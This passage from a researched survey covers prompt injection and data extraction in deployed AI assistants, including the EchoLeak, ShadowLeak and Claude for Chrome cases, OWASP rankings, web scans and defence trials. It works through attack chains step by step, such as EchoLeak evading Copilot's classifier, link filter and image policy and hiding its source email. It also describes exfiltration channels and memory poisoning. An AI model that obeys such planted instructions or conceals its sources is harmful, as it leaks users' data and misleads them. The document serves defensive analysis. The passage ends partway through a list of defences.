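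*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) examines models that can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. An attacker who knows a model's reply can therefore also try to recover the private question that came before it. The researchers created the memorised data by fine-tuning the models themselves, so their tests concern what is possible in principle, not what any deployed product has leaked.

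Searching outputs for exact copies of training data can miss leaks that paraphrase it, and a paraphrased medical record could do as much harm as a copy. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work arguing that a model's outputs can reveal the meaning of the examples developers used to teach it how to respond, even when the outputs don't repeat the examples' words.

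### Leaks from the context window

A model can reveal a retrieved document or a system prompt without having memorised it, because it can copy the text directly from its context. Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen, and it copied both sets equally well. The mailbox assistant could likewise copy a contract that somebody wrote yesterday. One successful request may expose the whole contract, whereas extracting training data from the weights usually takes many attempts and often yields text that the attacker didn't choose.

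How much a retrieval system can leak depends on what it fetches. If the application searches only files an employee is allowed to open, the employee gains little by tricking the model into revealing them. If it searches every file and relies on an instruction to the model to keep some of them secret, anyone who gets the model to ignore that instruction can read those files.

Leaks of hidden context are easy to mistake for leaks of training data. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) lists three well-known leaks, none of which involved training data. Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI revealed their system prompts in 2023. In 2026, the agent platform Moltbook leaked 1.5 million access tokens, which the security company Wiz attributed to an exposed database. Cooper's criticism of the five-word matches raises the same problem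 in research, because text that a model rebuilds from a summary in its prompt can be mistaken for text stored in its weights.

Deep and colleagues also tested how well different defences protect secrets in a system prompt. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt containing an authentication token, a database identifier and an escalation code. A second copy of the model attacked it with ten prompts per round and revised them after seeing the replies. The researchers switched off the model's built-in safety filters to isolate the effect of each added defence.

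Most of the defences failed, though some lasted much longer than others. Screening the user's input failed by round 39, and written rules against revealing secrets failed by round 49. Marking the user's text as data lasted until round 84. Telling the model that the system prompt outranked the user lasted until round 247, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277, so both would have looked nearly safe in a 25-round test.

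An output filter was the only defense with no detected leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. The filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. But the researchers also detected leaks by searching replies for exact pieces of that prompt, so a reply that paraphrased the instructions or encoded a secret could have passed the filter and gone uncounted, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

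Combining all the defences except the filter did better than any one of them alone. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 caused a leak. The most serious scored 0.10 on a scale where each exposed secret adds 0.30, so by that measure none revealed a complete secret.

### What prompt injection adds to extraction

A person who wants memorised text from a public chatbot can open an account and ask for it. The same weights serve every user, so hijacking another user's session exposes no more training data. It would also be slow. Ahmed and colleagues made 480 continuation requests to recover the Harry Potter novel from Claude, and an attacker working through a victim's assistant would have to send out each reply without the victim noticing.

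A jailbreak can still help with extraction, as it did with Claude and GPT-4.1, but the attacker types it themselves. Indirect injection is mainly useful for reaching data that only the victim's session can access, such as the mail and files that agents have exposed in deployed products. Attackers usually don't need it to get a system prompt, because anyone who can use the application can try to extract the prompt directly.

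The main exception is a model that a company has fine-tuned on private records and that only its employees can use. An outsider can't query it, but a planted email might make an employee's assistant do so. The attack would still work only if the model had memorised something valuable and the outsider had a prompt that brings it out and a way to receive the answer. Having the assistant search the company's files would generally be easier.

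### Defences for training data and secrets

The finding about repetition suggests deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training data, as a defence. It has to remove repetition within documents as well as between them. OpenAI had removed duplicate pages from GPT-2's data, but the Reddit links that GPT-2 memorised were repeated within a single page. Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without deduplication and found no benefit. The smaller model produced memorised text in 0.58% of its output with deduplication and 0.45% without it, possibly because a training run of the same length goes through a smaller dataset more times. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that an attacker who combined results from different prompts, model sizes and training stages could extract up to twice as much, even when the developers had deduplicated the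 data.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record, and S is any set of possible results of training. The guarantee is

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) measures how much difference the record can make, so a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a very small allowance for cases where the limit doesn't hold. In 2025, Google reported an epsilon of at most 2 for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a record. Since e² is about 7.4, including a particular sequence can make any output at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance for delta.

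Repetition weakens this guarantee too. If a phone number appears in ten sequences, the epsilon for all ten together can be as high as 20. The limit then becomes a factor of about 485 million, which is no practical protection. Carlini and colleagues noted a related problem with web data, where someone's contact details may appear on several pages and nobody has labelled which pages concern the same person. Differential privacy also slows training and tends to make models worse on rare material.

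Output filters check a model's replies for protected text. Google's filter often stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from reciting books in Liu and colleagues' tests, but Ahmed and colleagues got around it by changing the request and the generation settings. Developers also have to specify what a filter should detect, which is simple for three known passwords but much harder for all the private details in a web-sized dataset, especially if the model rewords them.

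Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text. Retraining without the text would achieve this but is expensive, so developers usually look for a smaller adjustment to the weights. It is hard to show that the text is gone. On Liu and colleagues' disputed five-word measure, the original Llama 3.1 405B scored as high as 92%. The chatbot version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning raised the score to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The chatbot version had not undergone unlearning, but the rebound shows why a developer should try to recover the text before declaring it removed.

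Developers can protect passwords and access tokens more simply by keeping them out of the prompt. The application stores them and uses them when the model requests an action, so the model never receives them and can't repeat them. The application still has to check whether to allow the action, because an injected instruction can make the model request it without having them.

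## Vulnerability reports from deployed products

A vulnerability report describes a flaw in a product that people use, whereas benchmarks such as AgentDojo use invented data and tools that the researchers chose. Typically, a security researcher finds a way to make the product leak data or do something its user didn't ask for, tells the company privately, and publishes an account once the company has had time to fix the flaw. A sound report shows that a complete attack worked at least once on the real product, with the company's own filters and permission checks switched on.

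A vulnerability report isn't enough to show how often the attack would work on other users, or whether anyone else ever tried it. Researchers can spend far longer on a product than most attackers would, and they publish only the attempt that worked. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the security company Aim Security took about three months to reverse-engineer Microsoft 365 Copilot, where it found a flaw it named EchoLeak.

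Many reports include a severity score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS. The base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how much damage it could do. The base score does not depend on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, so a flaw rated critical may never have harmed anyone.

### The lethal trifecta

Most of the reports about stolen data involve the combination that Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. The mailbox assistant has all three, since it can search the company's files, read strangers' emails and send messages.

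Users can also create the combination themselves by connecting separate tools to one agent, but sometimes a single tool is enough. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read private code as well as public bug reports, which anyone can write. The agent could also create pull requests (proposed changes to code), which an attacker could use to leak the private code.

Willison lists 17 attacks on AI products between April 2023 and June 2025 that used planted instructions to steal data. The targets included several versions of ChatGPT and assistants from Google, Amazon, Slack, xAI and Anthropic. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the channel that carried data to the attacker, though the models could still follow planted instructions.

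Attackers can get data out of an assistant in many ways, and Microsoft (2025) describes four in an article on its defences. A tool may be able to publish the data directly. The assistant may show the user a link whose address contains the data, so that a click delivers it. It may display an image from an outside website with the data in the image's address, which the browser requests automatically. The fourth way is a covert channel, in which the attacker learns one bit at a time by observing whether the assistant used a certain tool.

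Companies can miss a vulnerability even when they design carefully. Willison admired how Anthropic had designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent data theft, but in 2026 he linked to an account by Ayush Paul, who had found a hole in the design.

The trifecta covers data theft, but some attacks do harm without sending any data out. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that emails malicious links to the user's colleagues. The messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. For this, an attacker needs only a way to get text in front of the model and a tool that can do damage.

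### EchoLeak, one link at a time

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files and chats and passing what it finds to a model, which in early 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4. Only employees can use Copilot, but it can read emails that outsiders send them. Aim Security showed that an outsider could use a single email to take data from Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past each of Microsoft's controls.

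The first control was a classifier that checked incoming content for prompt injections. Aim's researchers got past it by writing their email as though its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia points out that such classifiers are hard to train because good examples of real injections are scarce. The task is also hard because many legitimate emails tell the recipient to gather documents.

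Next, Copilot had to find the email. It retrieves only material that seems relevant to the employee's question, and the attacker can't know what the employee will ask. The researchers therefore wrote one long email on many ordinary workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave. Copilot had no control at this point to block the email. It searched outside mail and internal files together and put the results in the same context window.

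The email then told the model to pick out the most sensitive information it could see and put it in a web address, and the model didn't refuse. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it. This is another example of the confused deputy problem.

Microsoft had anticipated dangerous links in Copilot's answers, so Copilot removed links to outside websites before showing an answer. The filter caught links written in the usual way but missed a less common format that looks the same on screen. At this stage, the attack still required the employee to click the link.

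An image removed the need for a click, because the browser requests images automatically. Another control, the content security policy on Copilot's page, blocked this at first. The policy lists the sites from which the browser may load images, and it included Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's site. The researchers found a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, that would fetch an outside address, although the employee first had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They then found one in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data to the attacker's server.

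Finally, Copilot normally names the emails and files it used, which might have alerted the employee. The planted text included an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot followed it. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

Aim calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack. The employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack began when the employee asked Copilot about a subject that the email covered. That condition offers little protection to somebody who uses an assistant every day.

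Several of these failures were ordinary web security mistakes that had little to do with language models, such as a filter that missed an alternative way of writing a link and an approved service that forwarded requests to anyone. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, find the same pattern in other attacks on web applications, where the model usually carries the attacker's input to software that trusts it too much, rather than creating the underlying flaw. But when they built a deliberately vulnerable application and ran it with seven models, some models were much easier to exploit than others.

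### What Microsoft changed

A company can fix an attack like EchoLeak without solving prompt injection, partly because the attack also relies on ordinary software flaws that can be repaired. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and less common links from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain situations. The first change makes it harder for an attacker to get data out, and the second keeps some outside text away from internal files.

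Neither change concerns the classifier or the forwarding service in Teams. Microsoft says it continually updates its injection classifier but doesn't rely on blocking every injection. It tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm. EchoLeak shows how hard this is, because Microsoft had already built two controls to stop data from leaving, and both failed.

Reddy and Gujral also list which of eight defences would have stopped each step of the attack. They suggest, for example, that it would have failed if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, which follows from how the attack worked. The rest of their comparison is less certain because it refers to "our tests", while they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments and relied on public information.

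Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and took five months in all to repair the flaw. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called this "on the (very) high side" and said this was partly because the problem was new, so it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June, after the fix.

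It isn't clear whether a careful customer could have avoided the risk. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, customers could restrict Copilot with data-protection labels or configure it to ignore outside email. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organisations exposed, which fits the *EchoLeak* page's account better.

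Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none either. Microsoft is in the best position to know, because any stolen data would have passed through its services. But its statement is the only real evidence that no customers were affected, since Aim couldn't see other companies' traffic and victims would have noticed almost nothing.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier email attack on Copilot, which a researcher reported in February 2024. The email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found inside a link, which the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Less than a year later, Aim also used an email to extract data from Copilot, but sent the data out in a slightly different way.

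A similar attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT, called ShadowLeak, left even fewer traces. It targeted Deep Research, a feature that carries out long research tasks on the web and can connect to a user's Gmail. An email contained invisible instructions to find sensitive messages, add them to a web address and visit it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored its staff's computers might see nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no sign of a campaign against real victims.

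### Reports from 2026

More such reports appeared in 2026, and agents' wider powers gave attackers more targets. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that published attacks on agents within about ten days in July. The table compares six cases, three of them in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude act in the user's accounts. The details of those three come from The Hacker News (2026), BeyondMachines and the security company LayerX, which found the ClaudeBleed flaw.

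| Case | Entry point | What the attacker could reach | User action needed | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, "ShadowPrompt" | A website the user visits | Email, documents, chat history | None beyond the visit | Patched in version 1.0.41 |
| Claude for Chrome, "ClaudeBleed" | Another browser extension | Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub | None once the extension is installed | Partly fixed in May |
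| Claude for Chrome, forged click | Another browser extension | Gmail, the latest Google Doc, Calendar | Approving the task, unless approval is switched off | Unpatched on 14 July |
| Amazon Kiro, project files | Files in a coding project | Sensitive files on the user's computer | Opening the project in a certain way and sending any message | Fixed in January |
| Amazon Kiro, CVE-2026-10591 | A web page that Kiro reads | Running commands on the user's computer | Having Kiro read the page | Fixed in June |
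| Alibaba Cloud | Error messages from the company's own service | Login name, network address, the agent's instructions | Using an agent to query the service | Promised to stop |

The three Claude for Chrome flaws show how a partial fix can shift a problem. ClaudeBleed let another extension give Claude any instruction. In response, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks with prompts that Anthropic had written. Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start those tasks, because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a click came from a person or a program. Three of the nine tasks have Claude read the user's email, documents or calendar.

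Manifold classifies the forged click as indirect prompt injection, although it hardly resembles one because the attacker can't write any of the text Claude reads. The attack does make the model follow an instruction the user never gave. The flaw worked the same way with Opus, Sonnet and Fable models. Strong resistance to planted text doesn't help a model here, since the prompt is genuine and contains nothing suspicious. The Hacker News describes Claude reading the user's accounts but not a way for the attacker to collect the results, so the demonstration doesn't show the full trifecta.

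The July work on agent memory was closer to a laboratory experiment. Some personal agents keep notes between sessions, as Greshake and colleagues' test assistant did in 2023. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) presents an attack called MemGhost, in which one email makes the agent store a false fact about its user and hide that it has done so. The false fact then influences later answers or actions. The researchers mainly targeted OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, but also attacked agents built with Anthropic's Claude Code.

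Forkast reports that the whole sequence succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against the Claude Code agent. The agents were real software, but the cases came from the researchers' own benchmark, so these figures are closer to AgentDojo's attack success rates than to evidence about OpenClaw's users. An attack on memory can also cause harm weeks after the email arrives, and the user may have deleted the email by then.

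In August, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reported an attack that took users' full chat histories from xAI's Grok without a click. The attacker's instructions arrived encrypted, so a filter that only checks incoming text would find meaningless characters. Grok then decrypted the instructions in its sandbox, an isolated space where it can run code. Ball and colleagues' proof about filters involves a similar gap between filter and model, but Adversa's attack needed no time-lock puzzle because a simple text filter can't run code as Grok can.

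A vulnerability report can appear long after the company fixes the flaw. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) appeared on 27 August, but Amazon had fixed the flaw on 15 January, so by then the flaw threatened only people who hadn't updated for seven months. Kiro is a programming environment with a built-in agent. Mindgard, the security company that found the flaw, had shown that a project's files could lead the agent to read private information and write it into Kiro's settings, from which another feature sent it out, though no single step looked much like theft.

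In the most recent case, the prompt injection came from Alibaba Cloud itself rather than an outside attacker. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a developer in China who was using an AI agent with the company's official command-line tool when ordinary queries began to fail. Some of the replies contained a long request in English for the agent to provide the computer's login name and network address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools, none of which the queries needed.

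The company confirmed on 2 December that the text was its own. It called the text a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and said it would stop sending such prompts. That doesn't fully explain what the developer saw, since a single request could return the same text if it carried the tool's exact identifying string. He sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. One other forum user tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't.

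The developer also checked that the replies came from Alibaba's real servers, which had a valid certificate. A cryptographic check on the tool's output wouldn't have helped, because the tool's owner wrote the injection.

### Disputes over severity

Security companies find many of these flaws, and most of these companies sell protection against such attacks. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's own guardrails, and Adversa sells a security platform for agents. This gives them a reason to choose high severity scores and alarming names, while the products' makers have a reason to play the flaws down. The findings can still be true, and in several cases the product's maker has confirmed them by fixing the flaw.

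Even official severity scores differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3, or critical, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, one category lower. Both treated the attack as needing no action from the user, so they presumably disagreed about how much damage it could do. Manifold rated the forged click in Claude for Chrome 7.7 in the default mode, where the user has to approve the task, and 9.6 if the user has chosen to let Claude act without asking.

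Anthropic closed Manifold's report of the forged click because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. Manifold had also reported that a setting in the extension's internal address could make it start with all permission checks off. Anthropic closed that report as informative, because only the extension can set the address, and only for tasks that the user has already agreed to run unattended. Manifold was concerned that a future flaw might let an attacker set it. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension and confirmed that both mechanisms were still there, but this does not establish how serious they are.

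Companies also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft counts an injection as one only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an unintended action. It says influencing a model's output is not enough, because any text in the input is there to influence the output. That standard seems reasonable, but people can still disagree about whether a particular case meets it. The software security company Checkmarx reported a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat that, like EchoLeak, used an automatically loaded image. Microsoft didn't consider it a vulnerability and didn't commit to fixing it. Google blocks the same route in Gemini by not displaying images from outside addresses.

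### Attacks on real victims

Researchers demonstrated nearly all the attacks above on their own accounts. Confirmed attacks on other people are much rarer, and the clearest took place in early 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how an attacker targeted Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers had set up an agent to sort the bug reports that people posted on GitHub, and the attacker put an instruction in the title of one report, which the agent followed. The attacker then exploited further weaknesses to release an unauthorised update of Cline, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

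The injection was one step in a longer attack on Cline's release process, and the later steps relied on ordinary security weaknesses, much as EchoLeak did. The people affected had only installed an update from a source they trusted and had never used the agent that the attacker deceived.

Some real-world prompt injections come from businesses. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* cites a February 2026 finding by Microsoft's security researchers, who identified 50 attempts over 60 days to plant lasting instructions in the memory of people's AI assistants. They linked the attempts to 31 legitimate companies in fields including finance, healthcare and law. One was a security vendor. The companies used "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The attempts were aimed at real users, but they don't show that any assistant stored the instructions or that anyone acted on them.

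Criminals have also begun to try prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. A planted page proves intent, but investigators must trace a payment or leak back to the page to confirm a victim.

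Prompt injection attacks are hard to trace. A company that discovers a leak may never connect it to an email that an assistant read weeks earlier, and in attacks like ShadowLeak the evidence sits on the AI provider's servers. The small number of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that few exist. The number may also be small because most criminals still find stolen passwords and ordinary fraud easier.

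## Incident counts, surveys and attacks found on the web

A vulnerability report describes a single attack, so researchers study how common prompt injection is by collecting incident records, surveying practitioners about their concerns, or searching the web for planted instructions. In 2026, the incident records and the surveys produced very different results.

### How OWASP ranked prompt injection first

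OWASP published the third version of its list of risks to language model applications in early August 2026. Earlier versions relied on practitioners' judgement, but this one also draws on recorded incidents. OWASP (2026) mentions "thousands" of incidents in its announcement, and the security companies Invicti and ReversingLabs give the exact figures from the list. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them contained enough detail to sort, leaving out about 14%.

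The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people, but they wanted the incidents to count enough to change a risk's rank when the two sources disagreed widely.

The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, meaning false but believable output, came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and finished seventh.

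It is unclear how prompt injection kept first place. If OWASP had averaged positions in the vote and the incident data, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed, would have ranked higher with a score of about 2. OWASP may have combined scores instead of positions, so that a big lead in the vote could make up for a low incident count. But Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect", in which strong defences keep incidents rare, so the ranking may depend partly on whether that explanation is correct.

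Both sources are also biased. The voters chose to take part, and people who work on attacking and defending these systems may worry more about attacks than about wrong answers. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak is in the US government's database even though Microsoft and Aim knew of no victims. But a company whose internal assistant leaks a file may never report it.

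### Four explanations for the low count

Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The best models of 2026 do resist injection far better than those of 2024. But in the same list, OWASP advises developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to limit the damage. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Security researchers also kept finding working attacks on products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which presumably defend their products better than most companies do.

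A low incident count doesn't show that defences work, because the count would also be low if hardly anyone had attacked. The companies that run assistants could help settle the question by publishing how many injection attempts they block. If defences are the reason for the low count, the companies' logs should contain many failed attempts, and successful attacks should be more common against poorly defended assistants.

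If the logs contained few attempts, a better explanation would be that attackers have easier options, such as stolen passwords and ordinary fraud.

Victims may also fail to notice an attack. A wrong answer appears on the user's screen, but a successful injection can include an instruction not to mention it, as the EchoLeak email did. This could help explain why the incident record contains so many more cases of misinformation than of injection. Even a company that discovers an attack may not have to report it. A new European reporting duty took effect in September 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, describes it as "aimed elsewhere". To estimate how many attacks go unnoticed, companies could put fake passwords in mailboxes that assistants read, then monitor for attempts to use them. Investigators could also review the stored sessions of a random sample of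 assistants.

The remaining possibility is that the databases contain many injections under other names. OWASP's categories mix causes with effects. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a possible result, and excessive agency means that an application has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. EchoLeak fits the first two, as well as improper output handling, which now explicitly covers software that automatically loads outside content mentioned in a model's output. The attack on Cline began with an injection and ended with a malicious software update, so a classifier could reasonably file it under supply chain risks. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident only one label, they could have counted injections under any of these other categories instead.

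This is the easiest explanation to check, because the records already exist. Someone could sample the 6,639 incidents and label each one's cause and effect separately. A public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, maps incidents to several classification schemes, including OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS's catalogue of attack techniques.

Mislabelling probably explains at least part of the gap. OWASP defines prompt injection broadly enough to include jailbreaks, so it would be strange for the category to miss the top ten if every matching incident had been counted. Defences may also be preventing some incidents, but OWASP's data can't separate that effect from a lack of attackers or reports.

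### Planted instructions on the public web

Researchers can count injection attempts without relying on victims' reports by searching web pages for them. The most detailed search so far is described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They processed 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches partly by hand to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss the subject.

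Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. They were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample. A further search of Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows what these were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

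| Goal | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or nonsense |
| Protect content or personal details | 4,093 | Don't reuse this page or train on it |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Recommend a product or write a good review |
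| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |

The share that counts as malicious depends on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but 78% of all the injections were in the site operator's own content, and many of these operators seem to have been trying to spoil their pages for scrapers. More dangerous instructions were rare. The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to make a system run commands, some of which would delete databases or files. Fewer than one in a thousand injections were attempts to steal data.

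Most of the injections were also crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common was a request for random numbers. About 87% were invisible to human visitors, often because they were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

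The search method may make the web's injections look cruder than they are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections directly told the model to replace its task, but they searched for phrases of that kind. The search would probably have missed a page written as if for a human reader, like the EchoLeak email. It also missed most injections in other languages, instructions inside images, and pages that show different text to AI agents than to other visitors. Common Crawl doesn't contain private email, where an attacker would put text meant for the mailbox assistant. The researchers therefore describe their figures as a lower bound.

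The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models given the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows which parts were hidden, so a planted instruction looks like ordinary content. The models almost never followed the injection when given the server's complete response, but about a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer because the input was too long for some models. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

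These models had no tools, so a model that obeyed an injected instruction could only write a strange summary. The experiment can't show how often an agent with access to someone's email would leak those messages.

Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers looked for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives, SecurityWeek reports. Most of the false positives were educational material about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, helpful guidance for AI agents, attempts to keep agents away or influence search results, and some malicious instructions. Some pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer. Google thought these were unlikely to work and found few of the advanced techniques that researchers have published, according to Slashdot's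 *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. But Khodayari and colleagues point out that it didn't estimate how common injections are on the web. The rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google excluded social media, leaving it for a separate study, although people have found injections there too.

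Security companies have found more sophisticated examples. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes injections that were disguised or changed over time. The team found them in the company's own monitoring data, which covers only the part of the web the company can observe.

The two campaigns that Zscaler reported in July 2026 had clearer criminal aims. According to Mascellino, the attackers in both manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages. One campaign used a page that posed as software documentation. It told coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, then explained how to send cryptocurrency to the attacker. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the real one.

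Zscaler tested both sites by running its own agent on 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the site with the real one. These results can't be compared directly with the 1.6% in the summary experiment, because Zscaler counted models and Khodayari and colleagues counted runs. Still, the fake documentation was probably more persuasive than most injections in the large scan, because it presented the payment as part of the agent's job.

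Zscaler's tests don't show that anyone else's agent paid. Two campaigns also can't show how common such threats are, and Zscaler sells protection against them. The fake documentation page also tried to cheat human developers, so its owner wasn't relying on AI agents for income.

The web searches give some support to the idea that incidents are rare because few people attempt serious attacks. Defences can stop an injection from working but don't remove it from the web, so searches can find failed attempts too, and Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections that sought data. But an attacker who wants one company's files would probably send an email instead of publishing a web page, and email providers are in a much better position to count those attempts.

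### Injection tools for sale

More criminals seem to be taking an interest in prompt injection. Proofpoint, which sells email security, monitors closed criminal forums and reported in July 2026 that people there were developing, improving and advertising tools for indirect injection. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, writes that sellers offered some of these tools by subscription. Underhill reported in August that prices started at about $150 a month, but that article also relies on Proofpoint's research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

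An advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it, and outsiders can't easily check what Proofpoint saw on closed forums. But if the tools do work, criminals will no longer need the skill to write their own injections, and the number of attempts should rise. That would allow a fairer test of OWASP's explanation, because incidents would then stay rare only if the defences were working or victims still weren't noticing.

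## Trials of defences that act on the model or its input

OWASP credits strong defences for the low incident count, but researchers can test defences more directly by attacking them. Many defences try to stop a model from following planted text by altering the text before the model reads it, training the model to ignore commands from the wrong source, or using a second model to catch the attack. Their designers have often reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and broke most of them by adapting their attacks to each defence.

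### Marking untrusted text

The cheapest defences change only the prompt. Microsoft researchers proposed one called Spotlighting, which makes it obvious to the model which text came from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted document.
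- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so the reminder runs through the whole text.
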